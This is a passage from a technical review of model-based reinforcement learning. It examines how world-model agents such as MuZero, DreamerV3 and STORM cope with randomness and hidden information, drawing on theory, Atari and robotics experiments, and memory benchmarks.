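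In a larger test, the same researchers added random noise to the actions of a simulated humanoid runner. At the highest noise level, the MuZero-style agent fell to the level of a baseline whose model ignored values, while the agent with separately learned values stayed ahead. This result is harder to interpret because the models were deterministic, and by the 2025 analysis the loss is unbiased for deterministic models, so something else may have caused the drop. The 2025 experiments tested the mechanism more directly, with stochastic models on seven humanoid and dog tasks. The correction clearly helped the MuZero-style agent on the humanoid and made little difference on the dog.

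### Chance and confusion

The uncertainty that hidden information causes adds to the uncertainty from true chance, as Barsainyan and colleagues show with a standard identity from probability theory. For an observation $o$, an action $a$ and the states $s$ that the agent might be in,

$$\mathrm{Var}[s' \mid o, a] = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{Var}[s' \mid s, a]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{s}\big[\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s, a]\big]$$

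The first term is the spread caused by true randomness, which would remain even if the agent knew the state, and the second is the spread that arises because the agent can't tell apart states that look alike.

For the drone with the edge sensor, a blank reading means that it is in column 2, 3 or 4. If all three are equally likely and it moves right in still air, it ends up in column 3, 4 or 5. The variance of its next column is 2/3, all of it from confusion. In the wind described earlier, chance adds 0.26, for a total of about 0.93, so confusion still accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance.

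Memory can remove only the confusion. In still air, a second blank reading after the first move right rules out column 5 and reduces the confusion about the next move to 1/4. A third leaves only column 4 and removes the confusion entirely.

A model without memory can be right about every single step and still be wrong about a sequence. The drone's model estimates a 2/3 chance of another blank after each move right, so it would give three blanks in a row a probability of about 30%. In still air that cannot happen, because three moves right always reach the edge. Some of the model's imagined rollouts would therefore be flights that the drone can never make.

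Barsainyan and colleagues separate information that is on the screen but hard to extract, as in ordinary Atari games, from information that is missing, as when the ball in Breakout is invisible in part of the screen. In the first coin-flip example, an agent that cannot tell room A from room B earns 5 instead of 10, the same as the best fixed plan, even if its model has the odds exactly right. If a sign in the corridor showed which room was coming, an agent that remembered the sign would earn 10.

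### Finding a rare reward by chance

Suppose an agent gets a reward only if it makes 20 binary choices correctly in a row. Random play succeeds on average once in $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) attempts, which takes about 21 million steps, 210 times the Atari 100k budget.

In the worst case, no algorithm does much better than trying action sequences one by one. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, for any algorithm, there is a deterministic task with $A$ actions and $T$ steps on which it needs at least $T(\lceil A^T/2 \rceil - 1)$ steps in total for an even chance of finding the best policy. For 20 binary choices, that is about 10.5 million steps. A learned model does not help on such a task, because every untried sequence leads to states the agent has never seen, and the agent's data give it no basis for choosing which to try first.

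In most tasks, however, different sequences lead back to the same states, and then a model can help a great deal. R-MAX, a method from 2002, treats every untried action as if it might give the maximum reward, so it plans a route to the nearest one. In a deterministic task, it needs at most $S \times A \times T$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states. On the ten-by-ten drone map, that limit is 7,200 moves, against about 25 million for random flying. The reward is equally rare in both cases, so the difference comes from how the agent explores.

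But R-MAX has to recognise each state and keep track of what it has tried there, which is impractical when the states are images. Dreamer and STORM instead explore by keeping the policy somewhat random, so they lose most of this advantage.

Rare rewards also deprive a MuZero-style model of its training signal. While every recorded reward is zero, predicting zero value everywhere fits the data. With those predictions, any model has a value loss of zero, however wrong it is about the environment. Later algorithms add a second loss that trains the model to predict the encoding of the next state. Voelcker and colleagues note that this lets the model learn useful transitions before the values are accurate.

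### Models that are right only about what the agent does

An agent can also settle on a bad policy even if its model makes no detectable mistakes. Suppose it chooses between two doors. The left door always pays 1, and the right door pays 10 with probability 0.2, an average of 2. The agent tries each door once, and with probability 0.8 the right one pays nothing. In that case, the model that best fits the data predicts that the right door never pays. The agent then always chooses the left door, and every reward it receives matches the model's prediction.

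Control theorists call this the closed-loop identification problem. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, trace it to the study of certainty equivalence, the strategy of fitting the most likely model to the data and then acting as if it were true. In 1974, Mandl showed that the strategy finds the true model if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state. Each action then provides evidence against every wrong model. The doors fail this condition, because two models can disagree about the right door and agree about the left. In 1979, Borkar and Varaiya showed what remains without it. If $p^*$ is the true model and the agent settles on model $p_\infty$ and policy $\pi_\infty$, the only guarantee is

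$$p_\infty(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)) = p^*(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)) \quad \text{for all } s, s'$$

The model's predictions are correct for the actions the policy takes but may be wrong for all others. The policy is the best one under the model but can be far from the best in the environment.

According to Mete and colleagues, world-model agents repeat this pattern, since they fit a model to stored data and then train a policy inside it. The analogy is reasonable but loose, because the theorems assume that the agent sees the full state, finds the best-fitting model and computes its best policy exactly. Dreamer does none of these perfectly, and its policy stays partly random, so it would eventually try the right-hand door again. Occasional random actions are much less likely to complete 20 exact choices in a row, and until they do, every observation fits a model that predicts no reward.

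Kumar and Becker proposed one of the first solutions in 1982. They chose the model by its fit to the data plus a bonus for how much reward its best policy would collect. The bonus has to shrink over time so that fit to the data eventually decides the choice, but slowly enough that the agent tries options that might still be good. Mete and colleagues applied the idea to DreamerV3 and STORM.

### How much model error a plan can tolerate

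A model that is nearly right everywhere can still predict a higher return for the worse of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Its main theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and excludes models under which all policies earn the same return. Any other model either ranks all policies exactly as the true environment does or reverses at least one pair. The result holds even when the comparison includes only near-optimal policies.

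Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also derives a condition that rules out large ones. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between predicted and true next-state probabilities over all states and actions, measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1. The model cannot reverse two policies by more than 1 point of total reward in both rankings if

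$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

The left-hand side is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. With a discount of 0.9 it is 10, and the model's error can be at most about 0.012. With a discount of 0.99 it is 100, and the limit falls to about 0.0001. Tasks with distant rewards usually need a discount close to 1, and therefore a far more accurate model.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical reversals are probably much smaller. But $\delta$ is the largest error anywhere, including on actions the agent has never tried. A model like the one in the door example fails the condition because of its error on a single neglected action, even if it is accurate everywhere else.

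### The effective horizon

PPO and DQN solve many tasks with little more than random exploration, even though worst-case bounds suggest that reinforcement learning is impractical. To find out which tasks are easy, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen suite of video games and 33 MiniGrid mazes. They shortened the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and listed every state in each task to calculate the best policy exactly.

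In 104 of the 155 tasks, the best action for an agent that will then play at random is also the best action for one that will then play perfectly. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon turns this observation into a number. GORP has two settings: $k$, the number of steps for which it tries every possible sequence before it starts playing at random, and $m$, the number of random continuations it runs for each sequence. With $A$ actions, the effective horizon is

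$$H = \min_k \big(k + \log_A m_k\big)$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest $m$ that gives GORP an even chance of finding the best policy. GORP then needs $T^2 A^H$ steps. The worst-case bound has the full episode length $T$ in the exponent, so a task with a small $H$ is far easier than that bound suggests.

In the task with 20 binary choices, if only the complete correct sequence is rewarded, a random continuation after the right first choice has a 1 in 524,288 chance of success. GORP needs hundreds of thousands of continuations to detect the difference between the options, and $H$ is about 20, the full length of the task. If every correct choice instead gives a reward of 1 until the first mistake, one continuation per option is enough, because the right choice yields at least 1 and the wrong one yields 0. Then $H$ is 1 and GORP finishes in 800 steps. Delaying all these rewards until the end of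 the episode changes neither the totals nor $H$. By this measure, delay alone does not make a task hard, at least for an algorithm that evaluates an action by the total reward of the whole episode.

Some sparse-reward tasks also have a short effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues put $H$ at 10.2 or less for the first 50 steps of Freeway. With $H$ at 10.2, the formula gives about 180 million steps, compared with more than $10^{25}$ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed under 1.5 million, so the estimate is still loose.

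Across BRIDGE, the effective horizon ranked tasks by difficulty better than earlier theoretical measures. Its rank correlation with the number of steps needed (1 means identical order) was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.69 and 0.58 for the best earlier measure. The effective horizon also correctly predicted whether PPO or DQN would solve a task in 86% of cases. Its estimates of the number of steps were typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

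Reward shaping is a harder test of the theory. It adds small rewards for progress without changing the best policy, and in principle it can turn the sparse version of the 20 choices into the dense one. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid mazes and compared the predicted speed-ups with the real ones. They describe the predictions as accurate, but the results are mixed. The effective horizon's predictions had a correlation with the real speed-ups of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for an older measure that ignores rewards beyond a short window. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while assuming that shaping has no effect would have been off by 1.3 and 1.9. The theory explains why shaping can help, but it is a poor guide to how much a given shaping reward will help.

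GORP cannot handle random tasks, because it learns a fixed list of actions and has to keep returning to exactly the same state. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) replaced its averages with regression, so that a neural network estimates the value of random play from similar states instead of identical ones. They tested the new algorithm, SQIRL, on versions of the 155 tasks with sticky actions, where the environment has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each step. In more than half of these tasks, an agent that always chose the action that would be best if it played randomly afterwards earned at least 95% of the best possible return. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the tasks where PPO and DQN both did, and in none of the tasks where both failed.

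This suggests that moderate randomness does not by itself make most of these tasks much harder to explore. However, sticky actions add only mild randomness, and neither study tested a model-based algorithm. The results apply to Dreamer or MuZero only to the extent that those algorithms depend on nearly random exploration to find their first rewards.

### Where trained networks depart from the theorems

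The proofs about MuZero's loss describe its exact minimum with unlimited data and a fixed policy. A network trained by gradient descent may never reach that minimum. In small, randomly generated problems with little randomness, Voelcker and colleagues found that training the model and the values together could get stuck even with the corrected loss.

The extra loss usually added to stabilize these algorithms trains a deterministic model to predict the average code of the next state. If a gust could blow the drone to either side of a pole, the average position is the pole itself, so the model may predict an outcome worth 0 when both real outcomes are worth 10. The value of the average code is guaranteed to equal the average value only if value is a linear function of the code, up to a constant, and training does not ensure that. The proof that a deterministic model can be enough therefore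 does not cover most of the deterministic models that researchers train.

SQIRL's guarantee requires a network that predicts well on new samples from its training distribution, as neural networks usually do. SQIRL makes this easy by collecting fresh data in each round and then training on it. In PPO, DQN and Dreamer, the policy changes the data while the network is learning from it, and the theory doesn't cover this feedback.

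The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation, such as an agent's ability to open a second door after learning to open the first. It applies only to tasks with a finite set of actions, which includes Atari but excludes the MuJoCo tasks and the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent chooses continuous forces.

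## Experiments that add randomness

Theory predicts that randomness hurts agents that follow fixed plans or search inside deterministic models, but not how much performance a trained agent loses. Researchers have measured this loss by adding randomness to deterministic games and simulators, and by testing agents on games such as backgammon, where chance is part of the rules.

### Sticky actions

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, and its emulator starts a game in the same state every time, so the same joystick inputs always produce the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses an algorithm called the Brute to show how much an agent can gain from this. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered, replays the best sequence so far, and occasionally inserts a random action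 to look for a better one. Because nothing varies, one try is enough to measure a sequence's score. The Brute never learns to react to a new screen, yet in an earlier test it outscored the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

To keep agents from succeeding by memorising action sequences, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, where the environment has a 25% chance on every frame of repeating the agent's previous action. They ran the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, with and without sticky actions.

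| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the same inputs lead to a different game each time, so the Brute rarely encounters a stored sequence again. Its scores fall close to those of random play, which Kaiser and colleagues list as 249 in Asterix, 372 in Beam Rider and 61 in Seaquest. DQN, which reacts to the screen, loses at most 11% of its score.

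Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well when each episode starts with a random number of idle moves, because the rest of the game remains deterministic. This test would therefore not have revealed the Brute's reliance on determinism. In Freeway, idle moves at the start have no effect at all.

Sticky actions are a good test for memorisation but a weak test of anything else. Machado and colleagues wanted them to leave each game as hard as before for any agent that does not rely on determinism. In the usual setting, where each decision lasts four frames, a new action starts a third of a frame late on average, and the old action lasts all four frames in only one of every 256 decisions. A model that ignored the delay would still be exactly right for at least three decisions in four. Machado and colleagues found that DQN did worse than in earlier published results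 in only three of the full set of 60 games: Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

Kaiser and colleagues repeated their SimPLe experiment with sticky actions, training both the world model and the policy on the noisy games. The model learned to account for the stickiness, and in most games the results were very similar without any retuning. This is encouraging, but the comparison is imprecise because they measured each result by how many steps Rainbow would need to match SimPLe's score, and SimPLe's runs differ widely. In Pong without sticky actions, where scores range from −21 to 21, its five runs averaged 12.8 with a standard deviation of 17.2, so even a large effect of stickiness could go unnoticed.

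SimPLe's stochastic model, which can sample different futures, helped even in the deterministic games, where the four frames the model receives do not always show the full state. Kaiser and colleagues compared seven variants of SimPLe, and the one with a deterministic model did not score best in any game.

### Noise on a simulated robot

In their 2019 benchmark, Wang and colleagues added normally distributed noise with mean zero to either the actions or the observations in Half Cheetah. Noise on the actions makes the body's movement random, while noise on the observations leaves the movement deterministic but makes the agent's observations of it inexact, so it tests how the agent handles hidden information.

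The scores below are averages over four seeds after 200,000 steps. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the actions run from −1 to 1. ME-TRPO is a model-based method that trains a policy on rollouts from an ensemble of networks.

| Method | No noise | Noise on actions | Noise on observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | 2,795 | 2,428 | 1,880 |
| PETS with random shooting | 967 | 1,129 | 217 |
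| ME-TRPO | 2,284 | 1,320 | 409 |
| MB-MPO | 3,639 | 3,373 | 2,356 |
| SLBO | 1,098 | 1,593 | 213 |
| Soft actor-critic, model-free | 4,001 | 3,531 | 1,147 |
| TD3, model-free | 3,614 | 4,257 | 896 |
| Cross-entropy planner, true dynamics | 14,777 | 11,485 | 1,639 |

Adding noise to the actions did little harm to most methods, though ME-TRPO lost 42% of its performance. PETS lost 13%, soft actor-critic 12% and MB-MPO 7%, while SLBO and TD3 improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise can help by making an agent explore more.

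Noise on the observations was far more damaging. ME-TRPO lost 82% of its score (1,874 of 2,284 points), and PETS lost 33% (916 of 2,795). Wang and colleagues conclude that PETS copes better because it replans at every step, which compensates for the uncertainty, but their results fit this explanation poorly. PETS with random shooting also replans at every step, yet it lost 78%, while MB-MPO, which does not plan at all, lost 35%.

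Learned models were not the main weakness either. The planner that used the true dynamics lost 89% of its score, because even a perfect model helps little when the planner starts from a wrong reading of the current state. Its noise-free runs varied so much, though, that the exact percentage means little. The two model-free methods lost 71% and 75%, which put them behind PETS and MB-MPO. That comparison somewhat favours the model-based methods, because Wang and colleagues tuned them for each task but ran soft actor-critic and TD3 with default settings. Still, this experiment gives no evidence that noise hurts model-based methods more than model-free ones.

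### Games with dice and random tiles

MuZero's model allows only one outcome for each action. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) developed a tree search over several possible outcomes. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero.

Stochastic MuZero splits each step of the game into two parts. First, the agent's action leads deterministically to an afterstate, such as a backgammon position after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state. The search tree is split the same way, so the search picks promising actions at the agent's decisions, as MuZero does, and samples chance outcomes according to the probabilities that the model predicts.

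The model has to learn the possible outcomes itself. During training, an extra network encodes what happened next as one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict how likely each code is. Schrittwieser (2022) reports in a post on the work that the model ended up with 21 codes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, which has no randomness, it used only one code and played as well as the original MuZero.

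In the game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to merge equal ones, and after each move the game puts a new 2 or 4 in a random empty cell. Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero, which cannot represent the random tiles, and also did better than the best earlier agents, which relied on built-in knowledge of the simulator. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) gives Stochastic MuZero's average score as about 510,000 and calls it comparable to other learning algorithms.

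Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong setting of a standard backgammon program, with a much smaller search. GNUbg looks three moves ahead and examines several million positions on average.

Niu and colleagues (2023) ran both versions on 2048 using *LightZero*, their toolkit for comparing algorithms of this family, and found that Stochastic MuZero only "marginally surpasses" MuZero. The large gap in the original experiment may therefore depend on the amount of training or on implementation details. Niu and colleagues also made a harder version of the game in which the new tile could be 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and there Stochastic MuZero began to struggle.

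The original MuZero also does better in random environments than its design suggests. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examines why, starting from a flaw that should mislead it. Suppose that entering a corridor leads to room A or room B with equal probability, that going left in A gives a reward of 10, and that nothing in B gives a reward. Suppose also that a trained agent goes left in A and right in B. In its data, "enter, then left" always earns 10, because the agent goes left only after it has seen room A. A deterministic model trained on these data predicts a reward of 10 for that sequence, although the expected reward for entering is only 5, so the planner may choose it over a guaranteed reward of 7.

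Two features of MuZero limit the harm. Its prediction for entering alone is correct, because the data for that step include both rooms. Its search also favours actions that have a high probability under its learned policy. If room A comes up less than half the time, the policy gives "right" the higher probability after entering, so the search rarely explores the misleading branch. The 2020 paper also notes that with chance nodes, the search cannot look as far ahead for the same number of simulations, because the tree branches on luck as well as on actions.

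### Five kinds of uncertainty in four Atari games

Barsainyan and colleagues built STORI to test more kinds of uncertainty than sticky actions cover. They distinguish five types:

- **Unreliable actions:** the environment sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one.
- **Random events:** something happens that the agent did not cause.
- **Changing rules:** the game switches to a different version partway through an episode, which statisticians call concept drift.
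- **Screens that need interpreting:** ordinary Atari games, which serve as the baseline.
- **Missing information:** versions that hide part of the game.

Barsainyan and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and STORM on versions of Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and Bank Heist, with 100,000 steps and three seeds for each version. Random actions replaced the agent's choice 30% of the time. The random events differed by game. In Breakout, a block survived a hit 25% of the time and gave no points. In Boxing, the two fighters swapped colours six or seven times per episode. In Gopher, a hole sometimes stayed open after the farmer filled it, and the points for filling it were lost. In Bank Heist, the robber's car occasionally jumped to another city. To change the rules, the researchers switched to a version with something hidden, once after 300 steps in Breakout and Boxing, and back and forth every 600 steps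 in Gopher and Bank Heist.

| Game | Agent | Ordinary game | Random actions | Random events | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | DreamerV3 | 60.7 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| Breakout | STORM | 24.2 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 20.5 |
| Boxing | DreamerV3 | 84.2 | 39.3 | 43.0 | 42.2 |
| Boxing | STORM | 86.2 | 29.5 | 54.7 | 22.4 |
| Gopher | DreamerV3 | 3,235 | 1,137 | 11,334 | 2,191 |
| Gopher | STORM | 3,812 | 1,304 | 951 | 2,315 |
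| Bank Heist | DreamerV3 | 562 | 198 | 664 | 683 |
| Bank Heist | STORM | 1,016 | 128 | 468 | 268 |

Random actions had the most consistent effect, cutting scores by 53% to 87% in all eight comparisons. In Breakout, DreamerV3 fell from 60.7 to 8.7 and STORM from 24.2 to 9.2. Barsainyan and colleagues point out that a player in Breakout has no chance to recover, because one wrong paddle move can lose the ball, while a player in Boxing can retreat and reposition.

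It is unclear from these results how much of the loss comes from the world models, because even a perfect player would score less if the game ignored 30% of its choices. STORI has no model-free agent trained on the same games for comparison. Barsainyan and colleagues explain that model-free methods need much more computation for meaningful results. That reason is weak at this budget, since the retuned version of Rainbow already matched SimPLe on Atari 100k. Computing time was still a real constraint, since testing two agents on 24 game versions with three seeds each takes 144 runs, or about 2,600 hours on a single graphics processor.

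The random events in Breakout can lower an agent's score even if it plays equally well. If a quarter of the hits score no points, an equally skilled agent scores about a quarter less, which would lower STORM's score from 24.2 to about 18. It scored 16.4, with a standard deviation of 2.0, so it may have lost very little skill. DreamerV3's score fell much further, but its score of 60.7 in the ordinary game had a standard deviation of 41.9 over the three runs. Barsainyan and colleagues write that random events cut Breakout scores to 15% of the baseline. By their own averages, scores fell to 23% for DreamerV3 and 68% for STORM, and 15% is closer to DreamerV3's result with random actions.

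### Hidden information and ways around it

STORI's versions with missing information hide different amounts of the screen.

| Game | What the agent cannot see | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The ball, except in one part of its path | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Breakout | The left half of the screen, 75% of the time | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Breakout | Everything outside a random circle | 1.9 | 4.0 |
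| Boxing | The score and clock | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Boxing | The right half of the screen, 75% of the time | 61.7 | 45.4 |
| Boxing | The opponent, 70% of the time | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Gopher | The gopher's tunnels | 1,521 | 936 |
| Bank Heist | The city blocks, in 75% of frames | 850 | 43 |

Hiding the score and clock in Boxing made no real difference, because neither helps the agent fight. In Breakout with the random circle, DreamerV3 scored barely above random play, which gets about 1.

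In Breakout, changing the rules partway through an episode did less harm than hiding the ball from the start. Barsainyan and colleagues suggest that the agents adapted to the timing of the change. A simpler explanation is that the agents played the first 300 steps of each episode under the normal rules. In Boxing, though, both agents did worse when the opponent began to vanish partway through than when it flickered throughout.

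Some high scores came from avoiding uncertainty. When the right half of the Boxing ring was often hidden, the agents kept the opponent in the visible half. In one run with changing rules, DreamerV3 learned to score as many points as it could before the opponent started to vanish. In Bank Heist with hidden city blocks, DreamerV3 stayed near the city gates and robbed the banks close to them, moving from city to city. Its average score was 850, compared with 562 in the ordinary game, but its runs varied too much to show a real improvement. STORM explored the cities, and its score fell from 1,016 to 43.

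A policy like DreamerV3's can be the right choice, just as a drone might take a longer route to avoid wind. But the policy's score is not evidence that the world model can predict what happens among the hidden blocks.

With random events added to Gopher, DreamerV3 averaged 11,334, more than three times its ordinary score. The standard deviation was 14,761, so one run probably accounts for most of the average. Barsainyan and colleagues attribute the result to the way they cancelled the points for a filled hole, which accidentally gave the agent something to exploit.

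### The claim of a 300-fold error

Barsainyan and colleagues also examined the world models directly and concluded that DreamerV3 and STORM "underestimate environmental variance by 300×". The number comes from a small experiment in Bank Heist. They repeated a single action for 1,000 steps in the ordinary game and in the version with random jumps between cities, then calculated how much the jumps increased both the variance of the real states and the variance each model predicted.

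| | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the environment's variance | 299.097 | 323.904 |
| Increase in the model's predicted variance | 0.00465 | 0.01216 |

The 300 is a difference between two variances, so the "×" is a mistake. For DreamerV3, the published gap between the environment's variance and the model's is 1.25 in the ordinary game and 300.34 with the jumps, an increase of 299.09. This equals the increase in the environment's variance, 299.097, minus the increase in the model's, 0.00465. Dividing the environment's increase by the model's would give a ratio of about 64,000 for DreamerV3 and 27,000 for STORM.

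Ratios that large suggest the two variances are in different units. Barsainyan and colleagues do not state the units, but Atari screens store brightness as values from 0 to 255, and networks of this kind usually work with values rescaled to between 0 and 1. Dividing every value by 255 divides the variance by 255², or 65,025. On that scale, the environment's increase of 299.097 becomes 0.0046, almost exactly what DreamerV3 predicted. For STORM, the environment's increase becomes 0.0050, so the model's prediction of 0.0122 is too high.

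This is a reconstruction from the published numbers, and one close match could be a coincidence. If it is right, DreamerV3 estimated the extra variance well and STORM overestimated it, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The experiment is also very small, since with a 0.1% chance of a jump at each step, 1,000 steps contain one jump on average, or about four if the game makes a new random draw on every frame.

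Two further tests in Bank Heist have similar problems. After the game's rules changed, the error rose about sevenfold for DreamerV3's model and fivefold for STORM's. However, DreamerV3's error before the change averaged 5.4 with a standard deviation of 15.8, so the baseline for its increase is uncertain.

Barsainyan and colleagues also compared how well each model predicted the next screen when the city blocks were visible at the start and when they were hidden. Over six situations, a hidden start raised DreamerV3's error by 1.15 on average and lowered STORM's by 3.32, and they conclude that DreamerV3's model is more brittle. However, one situation produced nearly all of DreamerV3's increase, which averaged only 0.17 in the other five.

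### Added noise and built-in chance

Adding noise to a deterministic game gives two versions that differ only in the noise, so any change in the score must come from the noise or from variation between runs. To judge whether an algorithm handles the noise badly, researchers also need to know how far the best possible score falls. They can rarely calculate that for a full-length game, so they need other algorithms for comparison, as when Machado and colleagues ran DQN alongside the Brute. Barsainyan and colleagues mention two other suites that add disturbances. Robust Gymnasium (2025) can disturb the observations, actions or dynamics of some sixty robotics and control tasks, and a 2024 suite changes the environment in six MuJoCo tasks. Researchers using these suites also need to know how far the disturbances lower the best possible score.

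Most added noise is easy to plan around. The noise on Half Cheetah's actions averages zero, so it hardly changes the average next state, and the best action with noise is usually close to the best action without it. An agent with a deterministic model can ignore the noise when planning and correct any error at the next step.

In backgammon, the probabilities of the dice rolls affect which move is best. A lone piece six points in front of an opposing piece can be hit by 17 of the 36 possible rolls if nothing blocks the way. A player has to weigh that risk against what the move gains, but a model that predicts a single outcome can only treat the piece as hit or safe. Good results with sticky actions or small Gaussian noise are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm would do well at backgammon.

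Games with built-in chance, such as backgammon, have the opposite drawback because they have no deterministic version for comparison. If an agent does badly, the cause could be the dice or anything else about the game. Niu and colleagues' version of 2048 with five possible tiles is a useful compromise, since it keeps the game's own kind of randomness and varies the amount. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) applies a related tree search to another puzzle with random pieces.

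In most of these tests, the randomness is drawn independently at each step, as with sticky actions and Gaussian noise, but a physical disturbance such as a gust of wind can last for many steps. A drone that has just drifted left can infer that the gust is still blowing and lean into it, but only if it remembers the drift.

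## Experiments that hide part of the state

An agent uses memory when it infers a steady wind from its own drift or steers around a chair it can no longer see. Researchers test memory by hiding velocities, playing cards or maze walls from an agent and comparing its score with the score of an agent that can see or remember more. A world model needs memory both when the agent acts and when the agent trains on imagined rollouts, because a model that has not stored the room behind the agent will predict a different room there.

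### Keeping track of what is hidden

Ideally, the agent keeps a probability for every state it might be in, known as its belief, and revises these probabilities after each step. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, give the standard rule. If $b(s)$ is the old belief, $a$ the action and $o$ the new observation, the new belief is

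$$b'(s') \propto p(o \mid s', a) \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor in front gives more weight to states in which the new observation is likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the drone with the edge sensor flies in the wind. Ignoring rows, it is equally likely to start in column 2, 3 or 4. The drone tries to move right, and the sensor shows no edge to its left or right. The rule then gives a probability of 7% for column 2, 48% for column 3 and 45% for column 4. After a second attempt with the same reading, the probability of column 4 rises to 74%. In still air, it would be 100% by then.

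DreamerV3 stores only the memory of its recurrent network, not a table of probabilities. The network makes a prediction and then corrects it with the real observation, much like the two parts of the rule, but nothing guarantees that the memory retains a fact until the agent needs it. Training favours retaining facts that improve predictions within one training sequence, typically 64 steps long.

The remembered facts also have to persist in the imagined rollouts. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) isolates this requirement with Concentration, a game in which the player turns over face-down cards two at a time to find matching pairs. Policies trained only on imagined games, in which the cards already seen either kept their identities or were all dealt again at random. Keeping the identities improved play in the real game. The imagined games came from a simulator that followed the game's known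 rules, so the experiment measures how much remembered facts help a policy, but a learned model could still lose those facts.

### A few frames or hundreds of steps

Many tasks that count as partially observable need little more memory than the four frames usually given to Atari agents. In masked control, a popular type of test, researchers hide either the positions or the velocities of a simulated body. When the velocities are hidden, a few past positions are enough to recover them.

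Masked control is also a poor measure of memory. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, ran these tasks with 30 seeds and found that recurrent agents with part of the state hidden usually beat memoryless agents that saw all of it. The recurrent agents had no extra information, so some other feature of their networks must have helped. Morad and colleagues found that a network with no memory nearly solved the easy version of a cart-pole task with hidden positions once it received the current step number, which does not reveal where the cart is.

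*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) suggests that a memory module can make a policy more expressive by adding parameters, even when nothing is hidden. It therefore compares each partially observable task with a fully observable version of the same task.

### Tests that need long memory

POPGym has 15 tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. The three that demand the most memory are Repeat Previous, Autoencode and Concentration. In Repeat Previous, the agent sees a stream of values and has to output the one from a fixed number of steps ago. In Autoencode, it watches a deck of cards and then has to reproduce the sequence. At the levels examined in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024), the three tasks require an agent to remember for up to 64, 104 and 208 steps respectively. Concentration probably needs less in practice,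 because agents without memory do fairly well on it.

Morad and colleagues trained PPO with 13 different networks on all 15 tasks, where an episode's total reward lies between −1 and 1. The best network, a type of recurrent network called a GRU, averaged 0.349, and a network with no memory averaged 0.067. Without the maze tasks, on which the memoryless network usually scored highest, the averages were 0.326 and −0.010.

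In Autoencode and Battleship, however, all 13 networks earned nearly the same reward. Morad and colleagues suspect that PPO is the cause. In Battleship, the observation may also contribute, because POPGym shows the agent the position of its last shot. An agent without memory can therefore sweep the board cell by cell. If one ship occupies one cell of a five-by-five board, this sweep finds it in 13 shots on average, the same as a player who remembers every shot, while a player who shoots at random and forgets needs 25.

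POBAX, a 2025 benchmark suite by Tao and colleagues, checks whether tasks are memory-improvable, meaning that an agent with more information about the state scores higher than one with less, all else being roughly equal. In its version of Battleship, the agent is told only whether its last shot hit. A second agent sees all its earlier hits and misses, and its score marks the best that memory could achieve. A third also sees the ships, and its score is a ceiling that memory often cannot reach. Tao and colleagues report that every task in POBAX is memory-improvable. They tested the suite with recurrent and transformer versions of PPO and a related algorithm, all model-free.

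### Recall to Imagine

Samsami and colleagues built Recall to Imagine, or R2I, by replacing the recurrent network in DreamerV3 with a state-space model, whose memory $x$ follows a linear rule:

$$x_n = A x_{n-1} + B u_n$$

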